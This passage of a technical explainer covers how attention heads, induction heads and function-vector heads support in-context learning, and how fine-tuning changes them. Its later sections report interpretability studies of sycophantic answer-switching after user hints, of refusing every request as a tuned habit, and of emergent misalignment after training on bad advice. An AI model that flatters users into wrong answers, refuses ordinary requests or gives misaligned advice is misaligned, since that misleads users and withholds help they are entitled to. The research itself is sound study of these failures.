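where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head adds a weighted sum of the values to the stream at position $i$:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j.$$

Only differences between scores matter. A position that scores 4 points more than another gets $e^4$, or about 55, times as much attention.

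Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. The query and key matrices affect only the attention scores, through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit. The value and output matrices affect only what the head copies from the positions it attends to, through the product $W_OW_V$, called the OV circuit.

A head reads only a small part of the stream. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the keys have 128, $W_K$ discards everything outside a 128-dimensional subspace. A direction orthogonal to that subspace has no effect on the head's keys, even if a probe can read it accurately. On average, only about 3% (128/4,096) of a random direction's squared length lies inside the subspace.

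### Two heads that continue a pattern

After the sequence A B C A, an induction head predicts B, because B followed the earlier A. One head cannot do this alone. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) notes that B and the second A initially have no information in common, so the query at the second A has nothing to match at B.

A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer solves this problem. It attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity, so the stream at B now also records that the previous token was A. In the table, each position has one block of numbers for its own token and another for the previous token. Each block is one-hot, with a single 1 marking the token as A, B or C. The induction head takes its query from the first block and its keys from the second, and a match scores 4.

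| Position | Token | This token | Previous token | Score for the query at position 4 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.02 |

Position 2 gets $e^4/(e^4+3)=54.6/57.6$, or about 0.95 of the attention. The head takes its values from the first block, so its output is roughly 0.95 of B, 0.03 of A and 0.02 of C. This raises the score of B as the next token. Without the previous-token head, every key would be zero, so each position would get a quarter of the attention and the output would be half A.

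A match score of 4 is enough only in a short text. With 100 positions, B would get an attention weight of $e^4/(e^4+99)$, or 0.36, and bringing the weight back to 0.95 would require a score of about 7.5.

The induction head depends on *composition*, in which one head uses what an earlier head wrote. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on position $j-1$, the induction head's key at position $j$ gains the term

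$$W_K\,W_O^{\text{prev}}\,W_V^{\text{prev}}\,x_{j-1}.$$

The two heads work together only if this product preserves the identity of the token, so the earlier head has to write into the subspace that the later head's keys read. This is K-composition. A head can also use earlier output in its queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that some of GPT-2's induction heads use Q-composition instead. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the later head uses that position in its query to attend to the token after that copy.

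If fine-tuning changes only the earlier head, so that it copies the token two places back, C's position now records A. The induction head's weights are unchanged, but it puts 0.95 of its attention on C and copies C instead of B.

Models can learn this arrangement in training. Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no MLPs, to recall the label of an item from a list of pairs. The first layer attended to the previous position, and the second matched on what the first had retrieved. In a simplified version, they showed that 19 numbers describe every set of weights that training can reach, and only three of these ended up large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the label with the matching item, and one outputs that label. Training these three alone gave almost the same learning curve. However, the simplified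 model stores each head's output in a separate part of the stream, while in real models the outputs have to share the space.

Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the keys by changing the architecture. Ordinary one-layer models barely develop *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. When the researchers let each head mix the preceding token's key into the current one, one-layer models developed this ability. The ordinary models had evidently lacked information about the preceding token in their keys.

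### Matching on a class instead of a word

Nothing in the score formula requires the keys to hold the identity of a token. An induction head matches whatever feature earlier layers have written into the subspace its keys read, provided that its queries carry a counterpart. Consider a prompt of eight tokens:

*apple : foo hammer : bar pear :*

At the last colon, an induction head that matches words attends equally to "foo" and "bar", because both came after a colon. If each has a match score of 4 and the other six tokens score 0, each gets $e^4/(2e^4+6)$, or 0.47, of the attention. Now suppose that a middle layer has written "fruit" at "foo" and at the last colon, and "tool" at "bar". A head that matches these classes gives "foo" $e^4/(e^4+7)$, or 0.89, of its attention, so it copies the answer from "apple" to "pear" even though the words differ.

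Olsson and colleagues found a head that behaves like this in a model with 13 billion parameters. The prompt had lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number stood for one of four combinations of month or colour with animal or fruit. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions. The same head also copied repeated sequences of random tokens, so it is an induction head in the literal sense too. This result shows where the head attends, but not which layers supplied the categories.

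#### Lower layers that compute and upper layers that learn

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, separated the two jobs in small transformers trained from scratch. Each prompt was a list of 41 pairs of an input $x$ and a number $y$, with

$$y=w\cdot\Phi(x)+\text{noise}.$$

The function $\Phi$ was the same neural network in every prompt, while the weights $w$ were new each time. The best strategy is therefore to compute $\Phi(x)$, which the model can learn to do during training, and then work out $w$ from the examples in the prompt.

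At each of the 12 layers, Guo and colleagues fitted linear probes for $\Phi(x)$ and for the best possible prediction of $y$. $\Phi(x)$ became easier to read through the lower layers and then harder, whereas the prediction became steadily easier to read with depth. In one model, $\Phi(x)$ could be read at the input's own token by layer 5 and appeared at the next token, which held $y$, at layer 6. The prediction began to form at layer 7. In a second task, where each input depended on those before it, every token held a copy of $\Phi$ for the token just before it but not for earlier ones. A previous-token head would produce this pattern if it copied a computed feature instead of a word.

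They also tested the upper layers by themselves, removing the first four layers of a trained model and giving the rest new problems that had no $\Phi$, through a small trainable input layer. When that input layer was a one-layer transformer, the result was close to the best possible, although a one-layer transformer trained alone learned essentially nothing. The upper layers must therefore do most of the learning from examples. But they do it by a kind of regression, combining all the examples into an estimate, so the experiment supports the division of labour more than matching and copying.

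#### The same steps in large language models

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues (2024) looked for three steps in Llama 3 and Falcon models. Each prompt contained four labelled example sentences, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new sentence. In the first step, the model encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, for example the colon in "Label:". In the second, it copies this encoding onto the label. In the third, it finds the labels whose encodings resemble that of the new sentence and copies those labels to the last token.

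The probe results are consistent with the first two steps. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, a linear classifier could read a sentence's class from the token before the label, and the sentence encoding built up over roughly the first 28 layers. Cho and colleagues then applied a classifier trained on that token to the label token. It also worked there, in the layers where the copying took place, even when they had replaced the label with a wrong one. The label token therefore held both the sentence's class and its own identity, which a head needs to match on the class and copy the label.

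To test whether induction heads use what earlier layers wrote, researchers cut attention connections in Llama 3 8B and measured its accuracy. It was 68.6% with no connections cut and 50.7% with no examples in the prompt.

| Connection cut in every layer | Change in accuracy (points) | Change after cutting as many random connections |
|---|---|---|
| From each example's text to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
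| From the new sentence to the last token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| From the token before each label to the label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| From the labels to the last token | −10.2 | −0.1 |

The last row accounts for a little over half of what the examples contribute (10.2 of 17.9 points), so the label tokens matter, but the examples also contribute through other routes. The second step looks much less important than the paper's description of the circuit as dominant suggests. The labels may also get the class directly from the words of the sentence, which this cut does not prevent.

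Cho and colleagues also found that more than half the heads attending strongly to labels did not favour the correct ones. This may help explain why the 70-billion-parameter model answered only 66.2% of questions correctly, while a linear classifier on layer 34 reached 84.3%. The comparison favours the classifier, which had 256 labelled examples while the prompt had only four. Still, layer 34 already held the information needed to answer many of the questions the model got wrong.

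#### Class in the keys, label in the values

The most direct evidence for class matching comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which used three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the prompts, each sentence was followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats (natural-log units), the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

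If heads match on class and copy the label, changing a sentence should affect the output through the keys at its label token, and changing the labels should affect it through the values there. Gao and Gao tested this by making each change and patching the resulting keys or values into a normal run. In Qwen3 4B, replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 nats of this. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. Exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the model's preference, and the values in the same layers accounted for 86% of that effect. In the eight heads that matched most sharply, patching only the values did not reproduce the effect of changing the sentence, and patching only the keys did not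 reproduce the effect of exchanging the labels.

About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class into the label tokens. The models never learned some features from the examples, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the label tokens of such prompts by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, while writing in random directions had almost no effect, so the later heads could use the feature but earlier layers had not supplied it.

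### Attention with nowhere to go

Attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the prompt matches. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first position, which researchers call an *attention sink*. In the A B C A example, suppose the first position acts as a sink with a score of 5. B then gets a weight of only $e^4/(e^4+e^5+2)$, or 0.27, although its key matches as well as before. If the sink's score falls to 2, B's weight rises to 0.85.

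Gao and Gao fitted the same arithmetic to the heads that copy labels, which they call readers. If $n$ of the $N$ label tokens match the query, their total share of attention should be

$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+r+e^{S}},$$

where $L$ and $S$ are the scores of a matching label and the sink, both measured from the score of a non-matching label, and $r$ covers all other positions. On prompts with twelve examples, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3 4B. Constants fitted there also predicted prompts with one example per class fairly well, with a median error of 0.07.

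The predictions failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the median error was 0.15 and nearly all of them were too high. Each head gave a nearly fixed share of its attention to the sink and another to the matching labels, so extra examples divided the same attention among more tokens. One head, for example, put a total of 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine. A sum over fixed scores is therefore a good description at one prompt length but doesn't fully capture how the scores change in longer prompts.

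The sink's score depends on information from earlier layers. Qwen3 4B has heads in layers 1 to 9 that detect when a label has appeared before, and by layer 23 this information reaches the last token as a single direction. When Gao and Gao added that direction to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score in three of the readers fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels' score. Earlier layers thus influence both what a reader matches and whether it reads at all. A probe could find the right class at every label token even in a prompt where the readers don't use it.

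### What models lose without induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. They measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, in the same short period when induction heads formed. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the drop. For the largest models, they had only correlations and examples as evidence.

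Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled induction heads in two larger models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They scored every head on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. As a control, they did this to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In a narrower intervention, they left the heads active but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one.

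One task was to recognise letter sequences with a repeating pattern, such as Q A Q A, given ten labelled examples. Another was to label pairs of words by their categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal, given twenty examples with four possible labels. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first task and 25% on the second.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Matching blocked in top 3% |
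|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeating letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| InternLM, repeating letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% | 61.2% |
| InternLM, word pairs | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% | 37.4% |

In a simpler version of the word-pair task, no example could share a word with the question, which made it a stricter test of matching by category. Removing the top 3% of induction heads reduced Llama's accuracy with ten examples from 99.4% to 69.4%, while removing random heads reduced it only to 98.3%. The heads that copy repeated tokens therefore also contribute when the examples and the question share no words.

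#### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that much of this effect comes from a different kind of head, the *function-vector head*, which writes a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

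In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads scored similarly high on the function-vector test. Removing the strongest induction heads can therefore remove some function-vector heads.

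To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

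The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this drop more than removing function-vector heads did. Ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases, which literal copying helps to predict. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as in-context learning.

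The tasks probably explain more of it. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is always one of the labels in the prompt, so a head can supply it by copying. Yin and Steinhardt describe prompts in which the target answer does not appear, so copying cannot produce it. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, and their blocking experiment does not make up for this, because a function-vector head may also need to attend to the labels to identify the task.

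Both studies also chose induction heads by how well they copy random tokens, a test that can miss heads that match on class. In Llama 3.2 3B, Gao and Gao found that the 16 heads with the highest scores on such a test kept other heads' attention on the sink, and that removing them raised the margin by about one nat. In Qwen3 4B, removing 20 readers chosen for their effect on the task lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads changed it by 0.02 nats. Yin and Steinhardt's result is therefore strong evidence against literal induction heads as the main mechanism in their tasks, but weaker evidence against heads that match on something more abstract.

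The two mechanisms may also work together. Yin and Steinhardt followed the Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and none had changed the other way. Gao and Gao compare function vectors to the signal that two heads in Qwen3 4B write at the last token. This signal represents the class of the new sentence, and later reader heads use it in their queries. If the comparison is right, function-vector heads can prepare the queries that induction heads use to search.

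### Testing whether a head reads a probed direction

Removing a direction from the whole residual stream affects every later component, so it cannot show which head was using the direction. A narrower test removes it from one input of one head:

1. Train a probe at the position that the head reads, and take its direction $u$, rescaled to length 1. For keys and values, this is the position that the head attends to. For queries, it is the position it attends from.
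2. Recompute only the chosen input without that direction. For the keys, this means $k_j=W_K\big(x_j-((x_j-\mu)\cdot u)\,u\big)$, where $\mu$ is the average activation. The head's other inputs, and all other heads, still receive the original stream.
3. Compare the head's attention, its output and the model's answer with those in a normal run.
4. Repeat the procedure with control directions.

For the keys, the change in the score is

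$$\Delta s_{ij}=-\frac{\big((x_j-\mu)\cdot u\big)\,\big(q_i\cdot W_Ku\big)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The effect of the probe's direction on a head's attention score is the product of two factors. The first is how far the activation extends along that direction, and the second is how strongly the head responds to it given the current query. The probe's accuracy depends only on the first. If the second is zero, the property in the keys doesn't affect the head's attention, even when the probe is perfectly accurate.

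The A B C A example shows why the three inputs need separate tests. Probes could read every property in the table perfectly. For simplicity, $\mu$ is zero here.

| Direction removed | Input | Attention on B | Amount of B in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "The previous token was A" | Keys | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "This token is A" | Query | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "This token is B" | Values | 0.95 | 0 |
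| "The previous token was A" | Values | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The second and third rows involve directions at right angles to each other. A head can match them because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ translate them into the same form. Similarly, in Qwen3 4B, the class direction at the label tokens had a cosine of only 0.07 with the direction that the two query-writing heads use. A probe trained at the label tokens may therefore fail at the last token even though the model matches the two directions, so the researcher needs a separate probe for the query.

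Gao and Gao ran this kind of test on the direction that signals a repeated label. On prompts with no repeats, they removed the 16 heads that detect repeats and added the direction at the last token at twice its natural strength. This raised the margin 0.90 nats above normal. When they removed the direction from only the query inputs of twenty readers, the rise was 0.61 nats. When they removed a random direction instead, it was 0.92. One reader put 0.91 of its attention on the sink in the normal run and 0.35 with the added direction. Removing the direction from the readers' query inputs raised this to 0.62.

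These figures show that the readers use the direction in their queries and that much of its effect comes through other routes. Gao and Gao put the readers' share at a quarter to a third. But removing the 16 detectors had already raised the margin by 0.15, so the added direction accounts for 0.75 of the 0.90, and the readers' queries account for 0.29 of that 0.75, or 39%. Even 39% may be too low. Activations usually measure about 18 along the direction when labels repeat and −21 when they don't, so if removal sets the value to zero, the readers get a signal roughly halfway between the two instead of the normal one for these prompts.

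A random direction is as weak a control here as it is for removal from the whole stream. The test gave similar results in the other two models, with the direction at its natural strength. Removing it from the readers' queries reduced the rise from 0.92 to 0.48 nats in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.69 to 0.61 nats in SmolLM3 3B.

Testing one head at a time would probably have missed the effect on the answer. Removing a single reader in Qwen3 4B never lowered the margin by more than 0.09 nats, so the model's answer may barely change even if a head's attention does. Many models also share keys and values between heads. Qwen3 4B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so editing a stored key changes the key that four heads use. To test one of the four, the researcher has to compute a separate copy of the keys for it.

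## What fine-tuning changes in attention heads

An attention head can contribute more to a behaviour after fine-tuning for three reasons. The head may have contributed nothing useful to the behaviour in the original model. It may have played the same role before but now have a stronger effect because its own weights changed. Or its weights may be no more effective than before, but earlier layers now give it more useful input. In this last case, restoring the head's old weights does little to repair the model.

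### New heads, stronger heads and better inputs

Suppose a prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and asks about one of them. A head at the last token gives the right object a score of 2 and the other six a score of 0, so the right object gets $e^2/(e^2+6)$, or 0.55, of the attention they share. Fine-tuning could raise the score to 4, and the attention to 0.90, either by doubling the head's query matrix or by leaving the head unchanged and doubling the signal its query reads. The head's output is identical in both cases, so patching it into the original model cannot show which change occurred. The table shows the results expected if each change occurred alone.

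| Intervention | New head | Stronger head | Better inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the tuned head's output into the original model | Behaviour moves | Behaviour moves | Behaviour moves |
| Copy only the tuned head's weights into the original model | Behaviour moves | Behaviour moves | No change |
| Give the original head the tuned model's inputs | No change | No change | Behaviour moves |
| Run the tuned model with only the original model's task heads active | The gain disappears | The gain remains | The gain remains |

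Successfully patching only a head's attention weights shows that fine-tuning changed where the head attends, but not why. Attention can shift because the query and key matrices changed or because their inputs did.

### Keeping track of what is in a box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "The apple is in Box F", followed by statements about six more boxes and then "Box F contains the". The object comes before the label, so a head that copies whatever followed the earlier "F" would not copy "apple". The paper compares LLaMA 7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was tuned on user conversations, while Goat and FLoat were tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning.

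To find the heads responsible in LLaMA, they used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. The replacement came from a prompt with different boxes and objects, and they kept the paths that most reduced the probability of the right answer. After removing redundant heads, they had 72, in four groups:

1. Structure Readers, at the earlier mention of the box label, gather information from that part of the text.
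2. Position Detectors, at the label in the question, copy this information and represent where the right object stands in the list.
3. Position Transmitters bring that position to the last token.
4. Value Fetchers, also at the last token, use the position in their queries, attend to the object and copy it.

Patching between prompts provides evidence that the middle groups carry a position. If prompt A asks about its third box and prompt B asks about its first, copying these heads' outputs from A to B makes the model name the third object in B, even though the prompts share no objects or labels. The Structure Readers' role is less certain because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from where those heads attend.

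They then ran each tuned model with only LLaMA's 72 heads active, replacing every other head's output with its average. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size had almost zero accuracy, so the original heads clearly still perform the task. But they account for less of the improvement than the last column suggests. Arithmetic training added 16 points, and the 72 heads retained only 7 of them in Goat and 6 in FLoat. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on those two models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The added heads had the same functions as the original ones. Some may have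 contributed weakly in LLaMA too, since path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff for which ones to include.

Patching head outputs from the tuned models into LLaMA showed which step had improved. The tuned Value Fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA's accuracy to that of the tuned models, as expected, because these heads come last and their output reflects every earlier improvement. Patching in the outputs of the tuned Position Transmitters, which feed the Value Fetchers' queries, was more informative. It also raised accuracy substantially, which shows that LLaMA's own Value Fetchers, with their old weights, found the right object more often when they received a better position signal. The rest of the gain could come from the Value Fetchers' weights or from richer information at the object tokens.

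### Strengthening, damaging and restoring a circuit

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 Small directly on the task they were studying, which is to complete sentences like "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". Earlier research had mapped the circuit for this task. Several heads, including induction heads, detect that "Mark" occurs twice. *S-inhibition heads* pass this information to the last token, where it steers the queries of *name movers* away from "Mark", and the name movers then copy "Rebecca". *Negative name movers* instead lower the correct name's score.

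Chhabra and colleagues subtracted the repeated name's score from the correct name's score. The difference was 3.55 in the original model. They also ran the original circuit inside each tuned model and compared it with the circuit they found in that model to measure how much newly recruited heads contributed.

| Passes through the training data | Score difference | Rise from the original model | Contribution of new heads |
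|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 2.77 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 8.01 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 11.96 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 23.28 | 0.41 |

New heads account for about 43% of the rise after one pass, 27% after three and 2% after 100. Most of the rise therefore comes from heads already in the circuit, an effect the paper calls amplification. For example, one name mover began attending much less to the repeated name. Another head, previously mainly a backup for the name movers, became a name mover, and its direct contribution to the score difference grew from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers, which work against the right answer, also grew stronger. Much of the rise is extra confidence, since a difference of 3.55 already makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

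Patching the fine-tuned heads' attention weights into the original model, one head at a time, improved the circuit heads' performance. Patching attention weights cannot show whether fine-tuning changed the heads themselves or their inputs.

Training on corrupted data damaged the same circuit. In one dataset, every sentence ended with the repeated name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"), and five passes over it moved the score difference from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now favoured the repeated name, and the negative name movers also reversed, lowering that name's score. In another dataset, the sentences ended with a random name, and the name movers stopped copying the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this at least partly to the name movers' inputs, because the S-inhibition heads had begun steering attention away from both names.

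The damage was mostly confined to the circuit, but the model was trained on wrong answers to exactly the sentences the circuit handles. Less targeted training might have more widespread effects.

The corrupted models recovered their performance when retrained on correct sentences, and largely the same heads played the same roles. This suggests that much of the old structure had survived in the weights. Jain and colleagues had stronger evidence for their counting models because they compared relearning with learning in a model that had never had the skill, whereas the correct sentences used here would have strengthened the circuit even in an undamaged GPT-2.

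### Comparing the important heads before and after training

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested whether models trained with different methods rely on different heads. They gave each model questions along with a passage that contradicted what it had memorised, and the desired behaviour was to follow the passage. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 58.6% to 96.4% on questions like those it had trained on. Gupta and Gupta then disabled the heads one at a time in the original model and in each tuned model they examined, and listed the eight heads with the largest effect in each.

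The DPO model and three supervised fine-tuned models each shared seven of their eight heads with the original. Two random sets of eight from the model's 336 heads would share 0.2 heads on average. Two models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, shared all eight, but that training had barely changed the behaviour, so a close match is unsurprising.

Overlap of this kind can be misleading without a comparison task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. With one common method, disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. The shared components were mostly MLPs that seem to matter for every task. Gupta and Gupta avoided this problem by considering only heads and repeating their search on a fact-recall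 task, which shared none of the eight heads. Their result is good evidence that the same heads stayed important after training, but it doesn't show whether those heads' weights changed.

The main evidence that fine-tuning adds new heads to a circuit comes from training on long worked solutions. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits for mathematics problems in original and tuned models. Supervised fine-tuning and training on another model's reasoning both added many heads to the circuit. GRPO added few, and many of those later dropped out. In the models trained on another model's reasoning, about two thirds of the original heads remained.

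But a head counts as new once it crosses the cut-off for inclusion, even if it already contributed a little in the original model. Park and colleagues also used different texts to build the two circuits. They used the original model's own style of answer for its circuit and the opening of a chain of thought for the reasoning model's, so some heads may have appeared because the text changed.

Disabling the new heads had inconsistent effects. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on a 2024 mathematics exam from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3%. After supervised fine-tuning, disabling about ten new heads often brought scores close to zero. However, disabling heads chosen for a trivia task also reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's scores to zero on all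 four tests, so a score of zero doesn't show that the disabled heads were specialised for reasoning.

### Changing what the heads read

Copying weights is the most direct way to tell whether a head has become stronger or is receiving better inputs. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) did this for a form of flattery in which a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer after the user writes, for example, "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their values from a prompt without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

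They then copied the original model's query and output weights for such heads into the tuned model, which still switched answers about as often. Copying the early layers of a supervised fine-tuned model into the model it was tuned from did raise the rate of switching, so weight copying could change the behaviour in this setting. The tuned model's tendency to follow hints therefore doesn't seem to depend on changes to those heads' query and output weights.

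In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary chat exchanges before the question, without any training. The original Llama 3.1 8B then followed hints on 69% of the test prompts instead of 22%. Patching six of the heads undid about half of the switches that the exchanges had caused. In this case, different inputs were enough to make the heads affect the model's answers, with no change to its weights.

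Reinforcement learning at the end of the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 pipelines made hints more influential. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention weights between the versions of each model from before and after this stage, in the six layers just below the first head that attends mainly to the hinted letter. This moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's response to hints. In the final round of controls, no random set of six layers moved the response by as much as 30%. That round excluded the layer containing the main head that passes on the hint's effect, because earlier random sets that included it had moved Tülu's response by 63% to 74%. The change therefore acts largely through what lower layers supply. It is unclear whether it began in those six layers or earlier, because their attention could also have shifted in response to new inputs.

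While a language model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had the original model write answers using the tuned model's stored keys and values, and vice versa, swapping them for all attention heads at once. They tested 12 behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA.

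Habits such as always replying in German or refusing every request mostly transferred to the original model when it used the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values, as did much of the emergent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never gave one by itself, but did so 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's keys and values for both the prompt and the answer so far. Skills such as extracting records or parsing sentences generally did not transfer, so they depended more on using the tuned weights to generate the answer.

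The tuned model's key and value matrices helped to compute the stored keys and values, so these are not purely inputs. But the original model still computed the queries and produced every output token, so many of the tuned behaviours did not need fine-tuned weights at that stage. This division was less clear with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, when the tuned models relied less on their own stored keys and values.

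### Three heads shared by misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the heads behind emergent misalignment in three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, trained separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Like Soligo and colleagues, they computed a misalignment direction for each model. They chose layer 23 of 36, where the tuned models' activations had clearly moved along this direction. Then they patched each of the 368 heads in the layers below from the tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation at the last prompt token turned towards the misalignment direction.

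Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, appeared in the top five for all three models. If the lists were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about one in a thousand. But the models shared a starting point, and the 50 pairs of answers that defined the directions all came from the medical model, so the three searches were not fully independent.

In the main test, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each tuned model's top five heads with the original model's while the tuned model wrote answers. As controls, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads that had the same distribution across layers as the top five.

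| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random five heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained at least as coherent as before, and in each model, intervening on the selected heads reduced misalignment more than intervening on any of the ten random sets. The effect was smallest in the medical model, where the 95% confidence interval for the advantage over random heads ran from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. Patching that model's five selected heads into the original model reproduced about 22% of the shift towards the direction at layer 23, compared with 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. Much of the medical model's misalignment therefore probably depends on other components.

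The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the three heads' outputs from one tuned model into another and measured how much the second model preferred prepared misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, the transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the second model's own outputs.

The replacement and transfer experiments used the same nine prompts, and the replacement experiment sampled 16 answers per prompt in each condition. All the models had the same architecture and original weights. The same heads may not matter in other models, or even after another training run. As in the box example, output patching also does not show whether the heads learned to write the misaligned direction or pass on a change from earlier layers. Loos and Eberle's results make the second explanation plausible for at least part of the effect, although they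 tested a larger Qwen model.

### How much runs through induction heads

Fine-tuning may plausibly use induction heads, since they can copy an answer or match on whatever earlier layers have written. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between induction heads and important heads in their tuned models. They identified induction heads with a test on repeated random tokens, and took the important heads from the 400 edges that attribution ranked highest. They calculated the overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

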